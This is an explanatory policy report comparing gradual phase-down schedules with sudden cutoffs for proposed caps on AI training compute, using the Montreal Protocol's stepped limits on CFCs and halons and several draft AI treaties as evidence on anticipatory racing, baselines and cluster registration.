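# Gradual phase-down schedules versus sudden cutoffs for AI compute caps

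## What a compute cap limits and how it can take effect

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation developers may use to train AI models. No country appears to have one in force, but researchers and legislators have proposed several. A cap could apply in full from a single date, or it could tighten in steps over some years, as the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting substances did. The timing affects how much danger a cap prevents, because a company that expects a limit has a reason to train a larger model before it takes effect, and that model will still exist afterwards.

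### Training runs and FLOP

The AI models these proposals concern are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips process text and other data and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A large run takes months. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

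All of this adjusting is arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic is the usual measure of a run's size. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP means a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, the number of operations that a chip or a data centre performs each second. A cap on training normally limits the total number of operations, not the speed.

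People worry about what a model can do once it exists, but nobody can reliably measure that in advance, so regulators use compute as a proxy. A developer has to plan the compute for a training run before starting it, so a regulator can learn the figure before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, adds that outsiders such as cloud providers could potentially check the figure without seeing a developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, which keeps the rules focused on the few richest developers.

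Training compute is a better proxy for a model's general ability than for its ability at a specific task. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better, but compute is a poor guide to whether a model can do any one task. The link between training compute and ability has also weakened. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after the main training run. Some models also now gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a training total leaves out. Algorithms are improving too, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year and a fixed limit gradually becomes outdated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which advocates a worldwide "pause button" built on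 compute, concedes this and calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy. It suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit.

### How large the largest runs are

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases on AI computing. In September 2025, its largest published estimate was about 5×10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A year later Grok 4 still topped the list, and no newer estimate has turned up since. The reason is probably secrecy more than the size of training runs, since most leading developers no longer publish such figures. Even the Grok 4 estimate rests on rather vague statements from xAI.

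Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. If that trend held for a year after Grok 4, someone has by now done a training run of about 2.5×10^27 FLOP.

Hardware is no obstacle to that. Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the whole site could work on one training run as efficiently as the original cluster did, it would repeat Grok 4's training in about a week.

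### One model or the total

Most proposed AI compute caps are per-run caps, which limit the FLOP used to train any one model. Under a per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer may train twenty models using 9×10^25 FLOP each, but may not train one model using 2×10^26 FLOP.

An aggregate quota, like those in the Montreal Protocol, limits the total that a country or firm may produce or use in a year. A country with a quota of 10^27 FLOP may use it all on one model or split it among ten models of 10^26 FLOP each. The quota could also apply to hardware, by limiting how many advanced chips a country's factories make. Al Ramiah and colleagues want FLOP ceilings built into the chips, backed by production quotas.

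A per-run cap can still allow a large amount of total compute. Lee estimated in December 2025 that one Microsoft site, Fairwater Atlanta, could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. A per-run cap set at that size would leave all 23 legal.

A per-run cap encourages developers to finish oversized models before it takes effect, while a quota on chips encourages stockpiling. Quotas also usually need a baseline, a past quantity from which permitted quantities are calculated. If each country may use 80 percent of the compute it used in a given year, and countries learn this before the year ends, they can raise their later allowance by using more compute in the remaining months. Choosing a year that has already ended removes this incentive, but it also rewards whoever was using the most compute at the time.

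### The dates that matter

An international limit reaches developers in stages. First, credible news gives them good reason to expect a limit. Governments then sign a text, which enters into force, usually once enough of them have ratified it. Each limit in the text then binds on a set date, which may fall years after entry into force, and a schedule with several limits has several such dates. The notice period for a limit runs from the first credible news to the date it binds, so it starts well before anything has legal effect.

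The EU's AI Act, though a regulation rather than a treaty, shows how far apart these dates can be. Erben and colleagues record that the Council and Parliament reached their final agreement in December 2023, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. In the twenty months from agreement to application, frontier training compute would grow nearly fifteenfold at its usual pace.

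News of a possible cap can come before even the earliest formal step. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across most fields) and pause advanced AI development on 3 September 2026, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported, and introduced it on 23 September. "Credible" is hard to define here. Hardly anyone would bring forward a run that costs half a billion dollars because of a bill with little chance of passing, but a leak from serious talks between Washington and Beijing could persuade developers to do so. Such talks take time and involve many people, so some notice is probably unavoidable whatever the treaty's text provides.

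Drafters also have to decide whether the cap covers training runs already under way when it takes effect. If it only bans starting oversized runs, a developer can start one the evening before and finish it months later. Banning developers from continuing such runs prevents this, but it also stops work on which companies have already spent a great deal of money.

### Whether any cap is in force

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a binding compute cap, and no proposal for one has come close to being signed. The European Union's AI Act allows developers to train models past its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but those who do take on duties such as notifying the Commission and evaluating the model for serious risks.

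In the United States, the Sanders bill and its House counterpart would halt training runs of 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. A cap at that level would be severe, because Grok 4 used about fifty times as much. Both bills are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and an executive order from the Trump administration rules out even mandatory licensing before release.

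Britain has a private member's bill against superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister to back it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill had little chance of progress without government support.

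The only ban passed so far seems to be in Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council outlawed superintelligence in November 2026. The councilmember who wrote the ordinance said the city cannot enforce it at present because experts disagree about where the threshold lies (Indiana Public Media, *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). A limit set in FLOP would at least avoid that problem.

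Governments have agreed to even less with each other. The September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping produced a line for reporting AI emergencies but no agreement to slow down, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who has called for a slower pace, concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach, as Hsiao (2026) noted in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. On 30 November he published an outline for legislation. The closest it comes to a limit is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. That wait would slow progress without capping the size of models or training runs.

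### Cutoffs, steps and notice

A sudden cutoff imposes a cap at its final level on a single date, with or without notice. A stepped schedule lowers the cap to its final level in several steps, on dates fixed in advance. It often begins with a freeze, which caps compute at its present level while everyone prepares for the cuts.

Both phase-downs and sudden cutoffs have to deal with models that already exceed the limit. One option is grandfathering, which lets models trained before the limit stay in use. The House bill seems to do this in part, since it would forbid releasing unreleased systems or changing existing ones, but apparently leaves alone those already on the market. Sorting old models from new can be hard. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, several developers had disclosed so little that it had to infer the compute from how well the models performed. Grandfathering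 also gives developers much of their motive to hurry, because they may keep any model they finish before the limit takes effect.

Anticipatory racing means training sooner or at a larger scale than planned because a limit is about to take effect. Frontier training runs have been growing fivefold a year with no cap in prospect, so only growth beyond that trend during a notice period counts as racing. The growth that would have happened anyway still adds to the danger.

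A sudden cutoff can still come with advance notice. Suppose the final cap is 10^26 FLOP and the largest run so far is 5×10^26. One treaty takes full effect on the day governments announce it, so if nobody expected it, developers have no time to race to train larger models first. Another treaty, announced the same day, takes full effect on a single date two years later. Both are sudden cutoffs, but under the second, ordinary growth would take the largest run to about 1.25×10^28 FLOP, or 125 times the cap, even if nobody rushed to beat the deadline. Two years is also roughly how long it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a determined company could nearly build one to train models before the cap applied.

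A stepped schedule could reach 10^26 on that same distant date but begin with a freeze on the day of the announcement. If developers obey it, no run exceeds 5×10^26. This schedule does much better than the sudden cutoff because its first limit takes effect immediately. Delaying the freeze by eighteen months would remove most of this advantage. A fair comparison between steps and cutoffs therefore has to separate the length of notice before the first limit from the number of limits that follow.

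Immediate limits are still difficult because someone has to be able to detect an illegal run on the day a limit takes effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the mechanisms they propose, especially changes to the chips themselves, are not ready to deploy. A freeze needs these mechanisms as much as a final cap does, but it asks companies to give up less on the first day, which may make governments more willing to sign.

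A cap's safety value is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe compared with no cap, and the downside of a timetable is the safety value lost. In an example with invented numbers, the chance is 10 percent without a cap and 6 percent with one that nobody anticipated, so the safety value is four percentage points. If racing before the deadline raises the 6 percent to 7, the timetable has reduced the safety value to three points.

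A stepped schedule could raise or lower that figure. Developers may race a little before each new limit takes effect, but the limit already in force restricts how large those hurried runs can be. It is unclear whether tightening in steps reduces the racing or spreads it out, and which design gives up less safety.

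## How the Montreal Protocol's stepped schedule worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty to tighten a limit in steps, and output figures from the time show how producers behaved as each limit approached. The treaty covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents. CFCs are cheap and non-toxic, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that they break down and destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. Governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

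### The three timetables

The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set three limits on developed countries' consumption of the five main CFCs. The first was a freeze, which capped annual consumption at the 1986 level from 1 July 1989. The cap then fell to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. The text set no date for ending consumption completely. Countries could also cancel the last cut by a two-thirds majority vote, if those in the majority accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

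Governments changed this schedule twice before any of its cuts took effect. The *Final Report* of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran the talks, records one proposal before the London meeting that would have ended production by 2000 but consumption only in 2005. At that meeting, in June 1990, governments agreed to end both by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to January 1996. The table shows when each limit would begin under each version. It includes halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers.

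| Limit, as a share of the 1986 level | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs: 100% (freeze) | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 |
| CFCs: 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| CFCs: 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| CFCs: 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| CFCs: 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| CFCs: zero | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |
| Halons: 100% (freeze) | January 1992 | January 1992 | January 1992 |
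| Halons: 50% | – | January 1995 | – |
| Halons: zero | – | January 2000 | January 1994 |

The London revision removed the small cut planned for 1993. Its text, which the US Marine Mammal Commission reprints, allowed 150 percent of 1986 consumption over the eighteen months to December 1992, the same annual rate as the freeze. The next limit was 50 percent in 1995, but the Copenhagen revision replaced it before it took effect. Developed countries therefore faced only three limits on CFCs: a freeze for four and a half years, 25 percent from January 1994, and zero from January 1996.

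The parties could move this fast because the treaty lets them vote to tighten limits on gases it already covers. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after official notification. Adding new gases requires an amendment, which countries have to ratify. According to UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992), the tighter CFC limits from London took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, while the amendment that added other chemicals did not take effect until August 1992.

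### Why negotiators chose steps

In 1987 many users of CFCs had nothing to replace them with. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in Senate testimony that Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls, arguing that alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work. He regarded much of the European case as self-serving (Benedick, 2005), but there was some truth in the objection. HFC-134a later replaced CFC-12 in many refrigerators and car air conditioners, but the main producers made only 189 tonnes of it in 1990, compared with almost 74,000 tonnes in 1995.

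Equipment already in use was another difficulty. Refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for half of all CFC-12 sales in 1986, and machines that leak need refilling for as long as they last. An immediate ban would have forced owners to scrap or convert many of these machines early, whereas the stepped schedule gave owners time to wear them out.

Governments also disagreed about how far to go. The United States came to favour a freeze, then cuts leading to a complete ban, but the European Community resisted. By 1 May 1987, experts from more than 30 countries had agreed in principle on only a freeze in 1990 and a 20 percent cut by 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In July, two months before the signing, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) still left open whether the 50 percent cut would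 come eight or ten years after entry into force. A schedule let governments sign without settling the end point, and the treaty required them to review the limits from 1990.

Waiting seemed fairly low-risk given the science of the time. Atmospheric modellers who met under UNEP in April 1987 calculated that a true global freeze would keep ozone loss below 2 percent by 2050. Firm evidence that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole arrived only after the signing. According to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, governments strengthened the treaty as the science became more certain and substitutes appeared.

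The July draft counted the start date of every limit from the treaty's entry into force, so slow ratification would have delayed them all. The final text kept that method for the freeze but set calendar dates for the two cuts.

### Quotas, trade and exemptions

Each country has an annual allowance for consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, and producing countries have a separate allowance for production. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Each gas is weighted by its power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. The limit applies to the weighted total, so a country may choose which of the five gases to cut. Small producers could also transfer production allowances to one another, which let firms close less efficient plants.

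A country cannot carry unused allowance over to a later year. This restricts how much anyone can make in a last-minute rush, although firms may still produce up to each year's limit and store what they do not sell.

Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members. From 1993, developed members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption, and developing members could not export to non-members at all. A factory that moved to a non-member country would therefore have lost most of its market. By August 1992, 82 states and the European Economic Community had ratified the treaty.

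Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each limit by ten years, as long as they stayed under that amount. Producers elsewhere could exceed their production limits by 10 to 15 percent of the 1986 level, partly to supply these developing countries. Between 1986 and 1990, CFC consumption rose 39 percent among the developing countries that reported complete figures, and it nearly tripled in Thailand.

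The July 1987 draft already spared uses without commercial substitutes from any eventual elimination. Under the later phase-out, the parties could permit some production for essential uses, asthma inhalers being the best-known case. The quantities were small next to the old trade: UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs* puts American output, weighted by ozone damage, at 676 tonnes in 1996, about 0.2 percent of the 1986 figure. (Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the treaty also covers, had exemptions of its own.)

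### A baseline already in the past

The negotiators chose 1986 as the baseline, which left producers little chance to inflate it because the year was nearly over when talks on the protocol began. The first session ran from 1 to 5 December 1986, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986).

The July 1987 draft still mentioned 1990 as a possible base year for consumption, which would have given countries three years to raise their figures. The final treaty used 1986, with a narrower loophole for factories under construction. A country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 total if it had contracted for the plant before 16 September 1987 and provided for it in legislation before 1 January 1987. Both dates had passed by the time the treaty opened for signature, so nobody could start a new factory to exploit the exception.

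But a past baseline works only if producers did not anticipate it. In March 1985, 43 countries meeting in Vienna agreed to negotiate binding limits in 1987, and a producer could guess that quotas would be based on recent output. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) looked for signs that producers had raised output to get larger quotas. Output of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, fell by about 3.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, then grew by 6.15 percent a year from 1983 to 1987.

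Auffhammer and colleagues modelled the United States and the other producers, mainly in Western Europe and Japan, as two players who each choose their output partly in response to the other's. An extra American tonne led the others to make 1.06 tonnes more from 1958 to 1974, and 1.78 tonnes more from 1983 to 1987. The American response to an extra foreign tonne fell from 0.84 to 0.58 tonnes between those periods. Together, they attribute to these changes, and so to anticipation of the treaty, about 200,000 extra tonnes, or roughly 7 percent of four years' output of the two gases.

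This estimate is probably too high. The foreign response had already reached 1.69 in the years from 1975 to 1982, before negotiations began, so most of the change came too early to be a result of the treaty. A more likely cause is the American ban on most CFC spray cans in 1978, after which foreign producers moved into markets that US firms had left. Auffhammer and colleagues raise this possibility too. They had only thirty years of data and acknowledge that their model may be misspecified. Some producers may well have padded their baselines, but the evidence is weak.

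A per-run cap on AI training, which needs no baseline, would avoid the problem.

### Production before the freeze

The protocol used 1986 as its baseline year, so producers could not raise their quotas by making more CFCs in 1987 and 1988. They could still build up stocks in the twenty-one months between the signing and the freeze.

AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* has the best figures. AFEAS, an industry programme, collected data from the main producers in the United States, Western Europe and Japan and from their subsidiaries elsewhere. The table shows the sum of its figures for the five CFCs.

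| Year | Output (tonnes) | Share of 1986 output | Limit for developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 976,000 | 100% | none |
| 1987 | 1,062,000 | 109% | none |
| 1988 | 1,074,000 | 110% | none |
| 1989 | 963,000 | 99% | 100% from July |
| 1990 | 658,000 | 67% | 100% |
| 1991 | 605,000 | 62% | 100% |
| 1992 | 526,000 | 54% | 100% |
| 1993 | 426,000 | 44% | 100% |
| 1994 | 233,000 | 24% | 25% |
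| 1995 | 146,000 | 15% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80,000 | 8% | zero, with exemptions |

Output matches the limits only roughly, because these tonnes are not weighted by ozone damage and some of the subsidiaries were in developing countries, where production could legally continue after 1995.

Output rose after the signing, but it had already been growing by about 7.3 percent a year from 1982 to 1986. At that rate, the companies would have made about 2.17 million tonnes in 1987 and 1988 combined. They made 2.14 million, so by this measure they did not rush production before the limits took effect. But the measure is generous, because 1982 was a low point and part of the later growth was recovery. If output would otherwise have stayed at its 1986 level, the companies made 185,000 extra tonnes over the two years, or about ten weeks' worth. The true figure is probably between zero and 185,000 tonnes.

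Sales trends differed between uses. A table of CFC-12 sales from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, shows sales for spray cans halving between 1986 and 1989. Growth in sales for refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 4 percent a year to about 7 percent, and then sales fell by a third in 1990. The number of refrigerators in use did not fall that quickly, so some buyers seem to have stockpiled CFC-12. But better servicing and recycling would also have reduced sales, and sales figures don't show how much gas was stored. Foam makers also bought more. UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) shows that sales for closed-cell foam, the kind used in insulation, rose by nearly a quarter in 1987.

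Official figures for 1989 are too inconsistent to help much. The treaty secretariat's 1992 report puts US production that year 26 percent below its 1986 level, while UNEP's separate US series puts it 3 percent above. The Soviet Union reported identical figures for 1986, 1989 and 1990. Both US series show much lower output by 1990.

The rush may have been modest partly because the first limit required so little. A refrigerator company that expected to find as much CFC-12 on sale the next year as in 1986 had no strong reason to stockpile it. The CFC industry was also growing slowly. Frontier AI training compute, at fivefold a year, would grow roughly seventeenfold in the same twenty-one months even if no one rushed to beat a cap.

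### What the later steps added

Production fell by about a third between 1989 and 1990, although the treaty then required only that it stay at or below the 1986 level. In developed countries with complete data, consumption in 1990 was 34 percent lower than in 1986. The secretariat called the decline in many countries "far beyond what is called for by the control measures".

Much of this reduction was easy. Spray cans accounted for just over half of the fall in CFC-12 sales between 1986 and 1990, and their makers could switch to propane or butane. Companies had also begun to prepare for the end of CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out, more than a year before the freeze and two years before governments agreed on a complete phase-out.

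CFC producers had commercial reasons to support international limits. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a more lucrative market in replacements. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how producers first opposed an international agreement, later supported one, and then raced each other to sell substitutes. The limits helped start that race. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) finds that they caused a substantial increase in research on alternatives.

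The cut in 1994 is a clearer case of a step forcing production down. American output in 1993 was at 41 percent of its 1986 level, far below that year's limit. In 1994 it fell to 25.1 percent, almost exactly the new limit. Without the step, American producers would probably have made more.

The new limits did not set off the small rushes of production that they might have. After the Copenhagen meeting, companies knew that their allowance would fall by three quarters in January 1994, and throughout 1993 they could legally have produced as much as in 1986. Total output still fell by 19 percent that year. It fell by another 38 percent in 1995, the last year before the ban, though the 25 percent limit would have kept any rush small by then. Substitutes probably explain the lack of a rush better than the schedule does, since production of HFC-134a quadrupled in 1993 and buyers had less reason to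 hoard a gas they were about to stop using.

It is hard to credit the treaty's success to the steps themselves. Dugoua's result concerns the restrictions as a whole, and a single deadline in 1996 might have encouraged just as much research. Such a deadline would have set no legal limit between 1989 and 1995, but production fell so far below the freeze that this might have mattered little until 1994. But a treaty demanding a complete ban would probably not have won enough signatures in 1987, when governments could barely agree on a 50 percent cut.

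### Halons

Halons put out fires without damaging electronics or leaving a residue, and they destroy more ozone per tonne than CFCs do. In July 1987 negotiators had not yet decided whether the treaty should cover them. The final text only froze them, from January 1992, but after Copenhagen developed countries had to stop producing and importing new halons by January 1994, with no partial cut in between.

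Ending production abruptly was easier for halons than it would have been for CFCs because a fire extinguisher may hang on a wall for decades without going off, leaving its halon available for reuse. The treaty counts newly made gas, and its definition of a controlled substance excludes gas inside a finished product, so existing extinguishers stayed legal. When owners took old systems out of service, specialist firms recovered and cleaned the halon, and "halon banks" passed it on to users who still had no good alternative, such as airlines and armed forces.

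In AI terms this was grandfathering, although with a stock of gas that leaks away or runs out, as a trained model does not.

The developed countries that reported data had cut their halon consumption by 24 percent by 1990, two years before the freeze. Some national figures were odd, though. Japan reported consuming three and a half times as much in 1989 as in 1986, but its figure fell most of the way back the next year. Stockpiling could explain the jump, but Japan's halon production hardly changed in 1989, and a reporting error is at least as plausible.

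### Baselines set in the future

The 1987 text based developing countries' CFC limits on their average consumption from 1995 to 1997, or on 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. These countries therefore knew eight years in advance which years would count.

The incentive was considerable. Under their eventual timetable, developing countries froze consumption in July 1999, halved it from 2005, cut it by 85 percent from 2007 and stopped in 2010. If a country consumed one extra tonne in 1995, its three-year average rose by a third of a tonne. It could then consume that much more each year from the freeze until the end of 2004, and smaller extra amounts after that, for a total of about 2.3 tonnes of additional allowance over the whole schedule. The ceiling per person limited the gain, but most of these countries were well below it.

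Later rules repeated the arrangement for the gases that replaced CFCs, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less. According to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, an early rule would have frozen developing countries' HCFC consumption in 2016 at its 2015 level. That was close to the worst possible baseline, because countries already have the most reason to increase consumption in the year before a freeze. In 2007 governments moved the freeze to 2013 and changed the baseline to average consumption in 2009 and 2010. This gave countries less time to expand, but the baseline years were still in the future.

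Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. In 2016, governments agreed that most developing countries would calculate their HFC baselines by adding their average HFC consumption from 2020 to 2022 to a fixed amount derived from their HCFC baselines. The fixed amount makes a country's quota less dependent on those three years, but each extra tonne consumed during them still raises the quota.

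It is uncertain how much countries inflated these baselines. A rise in consumption during the baseline years would not be enough to show that they did, because demand for refrigeration and air conditioning in developing countries was growing anyway. Their CFC consumption rose 39 percent between 1986 and 1990, at least five years before their baseline began, which suggests how much consumption can grow without an incentive to inflate a baseline. The HFC baseline is also harder to interpret because the pandemic disrupted production and trade during those years. A rise that reversed as soon as the baseline years ended would be stronger evidence, especially if stocks had grown at the same time.

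## Timetables in proposed AI agreements

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement bans training runs above a single threshold from the day it takes effect, and phases in only the registration of chips. The Montreal Protocol instead began with a freeze, followed by cuts on set dates. Some other plans almost reverse Montreal's order, starting with a complete pause and relaxing it once governments can check what companies are doing.

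### A ban at one level

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs would need no approval.

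Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the limit allows, and a run at the limit would cost only around a million dollars, according to MIRI's post explaining the limit. The draft has no intermediate level and no grace period for training, so the cap is a sudden cutoff.

The draft also seems to cover training runs already in progress. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as "post-training" and limits that to 10^23 FLOP, so a developer halfway through a large run would apparently have to stop. Finished models could stay in use, but nobody could do much to improve them. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a recall would not work.

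MIRI proposes a cap so far below the frontier mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a model that can do AI research unaided. Developers have formulas, known as scaling laws, for how much better a larger model will get at predicting text. But these formulas don't reliably predict dangerous abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

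The low limit also leaves some room for delay. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after the proposal, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year, though it suspects the true rate is faster. After two years at the estimated rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9×10^24 at the start, about twice what DeepSeek used for R1. But those one or two years are also a notice period, during which the draft does not limit training.

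### Why the largest clusters come first

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires countries to declare every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. An appendix gives target dates by which authorities should have recorded the clusters of each size. The table lists each date beside the time a cluster of that size would need to complete an illegal training run.

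| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The two columns match closely. If someone started an illegal run on the first day with 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors who found the site on day 10 would be just in time to stop it. But the largest sites could finish a run in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect, and to send people to the major data centres on the first day.

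Large clusters are also the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how detection gets harder as facilities shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Looking for smaller sites also means searching more places. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

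Most AI chips are in relatively few places, so registering the largest sites covers the bulk of them quickly. These sites can keep running in place with monitoring added, whereas owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into larger facilities. Moving them takes time and may require building more space first.

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find, list and consolidate every covered cluster, but according to the appendix, the search for the smallest ones would go on for two years. The most likely reading is that owners must report within 120 days and that authorities then spend the rest of the two years looking for those who did not.

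Even the early targets may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Sales records help, but about a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips may have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a government were actively hiding it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that registering chips in stages gives states more opportunity to hide sites.

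A stepped cap on training could follow the same logic. Governments would ban the biggest runs first and lower the limit as inspectors got better at finding small sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. Scher and colleagues don't propose a stepped cap for training. Under such a cap, runs between the interim limit and the final one would stay legal for longer, and some of those may be dangerous.

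### Why MIRI rejects smaller first steps

Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their treaty, but the stages are diplomatic, and none before the last limits training. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and some tracking of chips. They would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it, and the ban would then take effect in full. In the appendix, Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation, but they present it more favorably in the main text because it would let governments act before they are ready to sign the whole treaty.

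This route could have a drawback that the appendix does not discuss. Each stage would give developers more reason to expect a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and they could keep training at any scale until it took effect. If the stages took several years, developers would have several years' notice. Adding a freeze to one of the early stages would help, but the two governments would need a way to verify it by then.

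*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with smaller steps that leave AI research running for now but keep open the option of shutting it down. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late.

That is an argument against waiting, but it does not settle whether a schedule that begins with an immediate freeze is a good idea. Scher and colleagues make other arguments that apply more directly to such a schedule. A limit has to bind before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to police how people use the model as well as how they train new ones. And if nobody knows where the danger starts, any interim limit might be above that point.

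However, when MIRI explained its thresholds, it also said it did not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. By that judgement, a freeze at the late-2025 level would have been tolerable for a while, and the reasons for a lower cap were uncertainty and better algorithms. This is harder to say of a freeze today, after another year of growth.

### The other proposed limits

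Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specify a limit. These are the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban level compared with Grok 4 |
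|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1/500 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 1/50 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 2 times |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 2 times |

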